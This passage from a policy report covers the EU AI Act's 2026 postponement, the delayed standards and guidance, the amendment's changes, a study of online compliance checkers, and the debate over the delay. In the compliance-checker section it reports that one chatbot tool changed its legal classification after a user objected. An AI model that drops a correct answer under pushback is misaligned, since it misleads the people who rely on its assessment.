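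A good translation of the law helped the team where the law required something that engineers also wanted. It helped much less with duties meant to let outsiders check the work. But some of the team's reluctance was reasonable. About 18 months after the law was passed, the Commission had still not published the simplified documentation form for small companies, and the team could not tell whether to write the full version or wait.

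## How the Act was put into effect and then postponed

The simplified form was one of several aids that the EU had promised companies but not yet delivered. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages over the next three years. When the largest group of duties was about to start, no harmonised standard (a technical standard that companies can follow to be presumed compliant) had taken legal effect, and the EU postponed the date.

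### The timetable

The dates below come from the 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, and from *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
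| Ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Much of the Act therefore already applies. The four extra months are only for marking synthetic text, images, audio and video. As Slovenia's regulator AKOS explains, the other transparency duties, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes, started on time. Enforcement of the rules in force also began in August 2026. That November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

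The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025. It wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, but the final law has fixed dates. A deal expected in late April 2026 was delayed because Parliament and the Council still disagreed about the products in Annex I, according to a briefing on Mondaq. Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have started.

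For eight months, companies had to prepare for a deadline that was still legally in force but would probably be postponed. Lai and colleagues ran their survey in the middle of this period, so some of the organisations that had not finished preparing may have had good reason to wait.

The new dates also determine which systems are exempt from the duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. One unit sold before that date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A recruitment system first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the Act's technical documentation or conformity assessment, as long as its design did not change significantly. Under the old timetable, it would have needed both before its first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply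 by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### What was late

The legislators say in the amendment's preamble that the postponement was needed because standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure they adopted in October to save time. If a draft passes its public enquiry, the bodies skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. Companies get a standard sooner, but it may have known flaws.

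The shortcut also makes the earlier stages more important, and outsiders have had trouble following them. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

The first standard to be completed was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, about 18 months after the original deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a "fundamental step towards regulatory compliance". The standard covers how a provider organises its work, but it does not specify what level of accuracy is "appropriate" or how much risk may remain, the kind of question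 that the 2021 draft had left to standards.

The remaining harmonised standards were still being developed in October 2026. The risk management standard was open for public comment until 11 November, according to the German standards institute DIN (2026). EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its public enquiry to legal effect. At the same pace, the risk management standard would take legal effect around September 2027, leaving companies about three months to apply it before the Annex III duties start.

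Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards from the responsible committee and 35 under development. The number published overstates progress, because it includes technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, neither of which explains how a provider can meet the high-risk requirements.

The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late. They were due on 2 February 2026, and the Commission missed a later date too, according to *EU Commission Delays Critical AI Act High-Risk System Guidance for Second Time* by the technology firm Foxxelabs. A draft was out by mid-June, when the Irish law firm Arthur Cox summarised it in *EU AI Act* (2026), and it was still a draft when researchers cited it in September. Companies therefore spent the last months before the original deadline without final guidance on whether the duties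 applied to them.

The Act's governance rules applied from August 2025, but Foxxelabs reports that Ireland planned to set up its national coordinating authority only by 1 August 2026. Uuk reports that at least some member states discussed their experience with market surveillance and enforcing prohibitions at the November 2026 meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate their work.

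### What else the amendment changed

The amendment reduces the burden on smaller firms in several ways. All small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may now meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option that the original Act reserved for the very smallest. The amendment also creates a category of "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized business. These companies may use the simplified documentation form and face lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the cap is now the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

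The duty to train staff is now weaker for all providers and deployers (organisations that use AI in their own work). They originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support it without guaranteeing any particular level.

Another change addresses the "compliance dilemma" over using sensitive data to test for bias. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The company must still show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. It also may not give other parties access to the data, which could be difficult for a small firm that relies on an outside specialist for testing.

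Manufacturers gained the most. The new definition of "safety component", a term BMW had found too broad, excludes AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Lift software that plans stops to save energy would normally be excluded, while software that detects a person caught in the door would be covered. Machinery has moved out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing safety law already gives equal protection, so that overlapping duties can be reduced.

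Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has also banned the sale of AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system to produce such material. The preamble lists possible safeguards, such as filters and training a model to refuse, but does not set an acceptable failure rate. Providers of image generators must therefore judge what is adequate, much as providers of high-risk systems do, but without a long transition period.

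Finally, the Commission's AI Office gained exclusive authority over many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. This spares national authorities some of the technically hardest cases, but they will remain responsible for most recruitment or credit-scoring systems from smaller providers.

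### Official help and online compliance checkers

According to its *AI Act* page, the European Commission supports companies with a Service Desk for questions, an online information platform, and the AI Pact, under which firms volunteer to meet the main obligations early. It has also published guidelines on the prohibitions and on what counts as an AI system. In November 2026 it released a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers must carry out before using an Annex III system. Uuk reports that comments are open until 15 January 2027 and that deployers could volunteer to test the template.

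Many companies will first encounter the Act through a compliance checker, an online tool that asks about an AI system and reports which rules apply. The Commission, consultancies, non-profit organisations and individual enthusiasts all run them. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) identified 45 checkers and selected 12 for study, after excluding those that were inaccessible, little used, based on early drafts of the Act or purely informational. They report an estimated 344,000 visits to the most popular checker in May 2026.

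Eight of the 12 tools were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as model documentation or test results. The researchers wrote six scenarios, including software that screens CVs, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, and entered each into all eight questionnaires. This gave them 48 reports, which they examined for clear conclusions and usable advice. They also checked which of 18 selected articles each of the 12 tools covered.

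The tools were much better at sorting systems into risk classes than at explaining what to do next. Ten of the 12 covered the prohibitions and the high-risk classification, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers, including the Commission's tool, covered those articles. A company that sells CV-screening software could learn from the Commission's tool that the software is high-risk, but not how to test its data or design human oversight.

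The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a qualifying word such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13% to 23% in scientific texts. For the Commission's tool, the figure was 83%. Words such as "must" or "should" appeared in 220 sentences across the reports, but only 52 of these gave an instruction the user could carry out. Most of the others named a duty without explaining how to fulfil it.

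Some results were wrong or unstable. One questionnaire treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only certain uses by law enforcement. One chatbot, when run on one language model, classified a system as prohibited, but when run on a newer model, it classified the same system as high-risk. The chatbot also changed its answer after a user objected. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

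The word count cannot distinguish sensible caution from evasion, because a lawyer would also hedge when the facts are incomplete. Some of the tools are meant only to identify a risk class, and Tao and colleagues did not establish a definitive legal answer for every scenario. On the other hand, the researchers knew the Act and entered carefully prepared facts, whereas a developer who misunderstood a term like "biometric identification" would probably get worse results, with no warning that anything was wrong.

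The checkers give free help to practitioners who do not know which risk class their product belongs to. This was the cheapest part of legal advice, and small firms struggle to staff the work that comes after it.

### The dispute over the postponement

Banks welcomed the extra time, as Clancy reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so they had much to prepare. Politicians also supported the delay. In *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the AI research project ALFIE, the public policy scholar Philip Haynes reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought too much regulation was holding back industrial AI, and that most member states favoured adjusting the timetable.

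The best argument for waiting is that, without standards to follow, a company has to guess what an assessor will accept. If it guesses wrong, it has to pay to redo the work, which a large bank can absorb more easily than a start-up. In a country with no working authority, a duty that started on time would have bound mainly the companies that were willing to comply anyway.

Haynes also reports, without quoting any of them, that some civil society organisations saw the amendment as a retreat from hard-won consumer and human rights. Their case is strong on at least one point, because standards are voluntary and a company can record where its data came from or test a recruitment system for bias without them. The postponement leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without these protections for another 16 months, or longer if the system qualifies for the exemption for products already on sale.

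Privacy and anti-discrimination law still apply during the delay, but they are harder to enforce without evidence. Under the AI Act, an equality body that suspects a recruitment system of discriminating can ask to see the documentation the Act requires, but the provider does not have to produce it until December 2027.

The EU did not postpone the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. In an open letter that Uuk describes, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to enforce these rules fully and to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about their own models. Verification is also a concern for most Annex III systems, because their providers will assess themselves.

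In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticizes the postponement from the opposite direction. She argues that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that the EU has only given itself more time. For Annex III systems, the text largely supports her. The amendment does not change the wording of Articles 9 and 12 to 15, so the duties on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy will be the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. "Cosmetic" is a less fair description of the changes for manufacturers, because some of their systems will no longer count as high-risk.

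It is harder to judge whether the duties are excessive, because no provider has yet had to meet them in full. Understaffed firms will gain from the extra time only if they use it to hire and train people. The delay weakens their incentive to do so, because it rewards companies that did nothing to prepare.

With fixed dates, companies at least know when to be ready. But if the standards bodies deliver the remaining standards late again, the duties will start without them unless Parliament and the Council amend the Act a second time.
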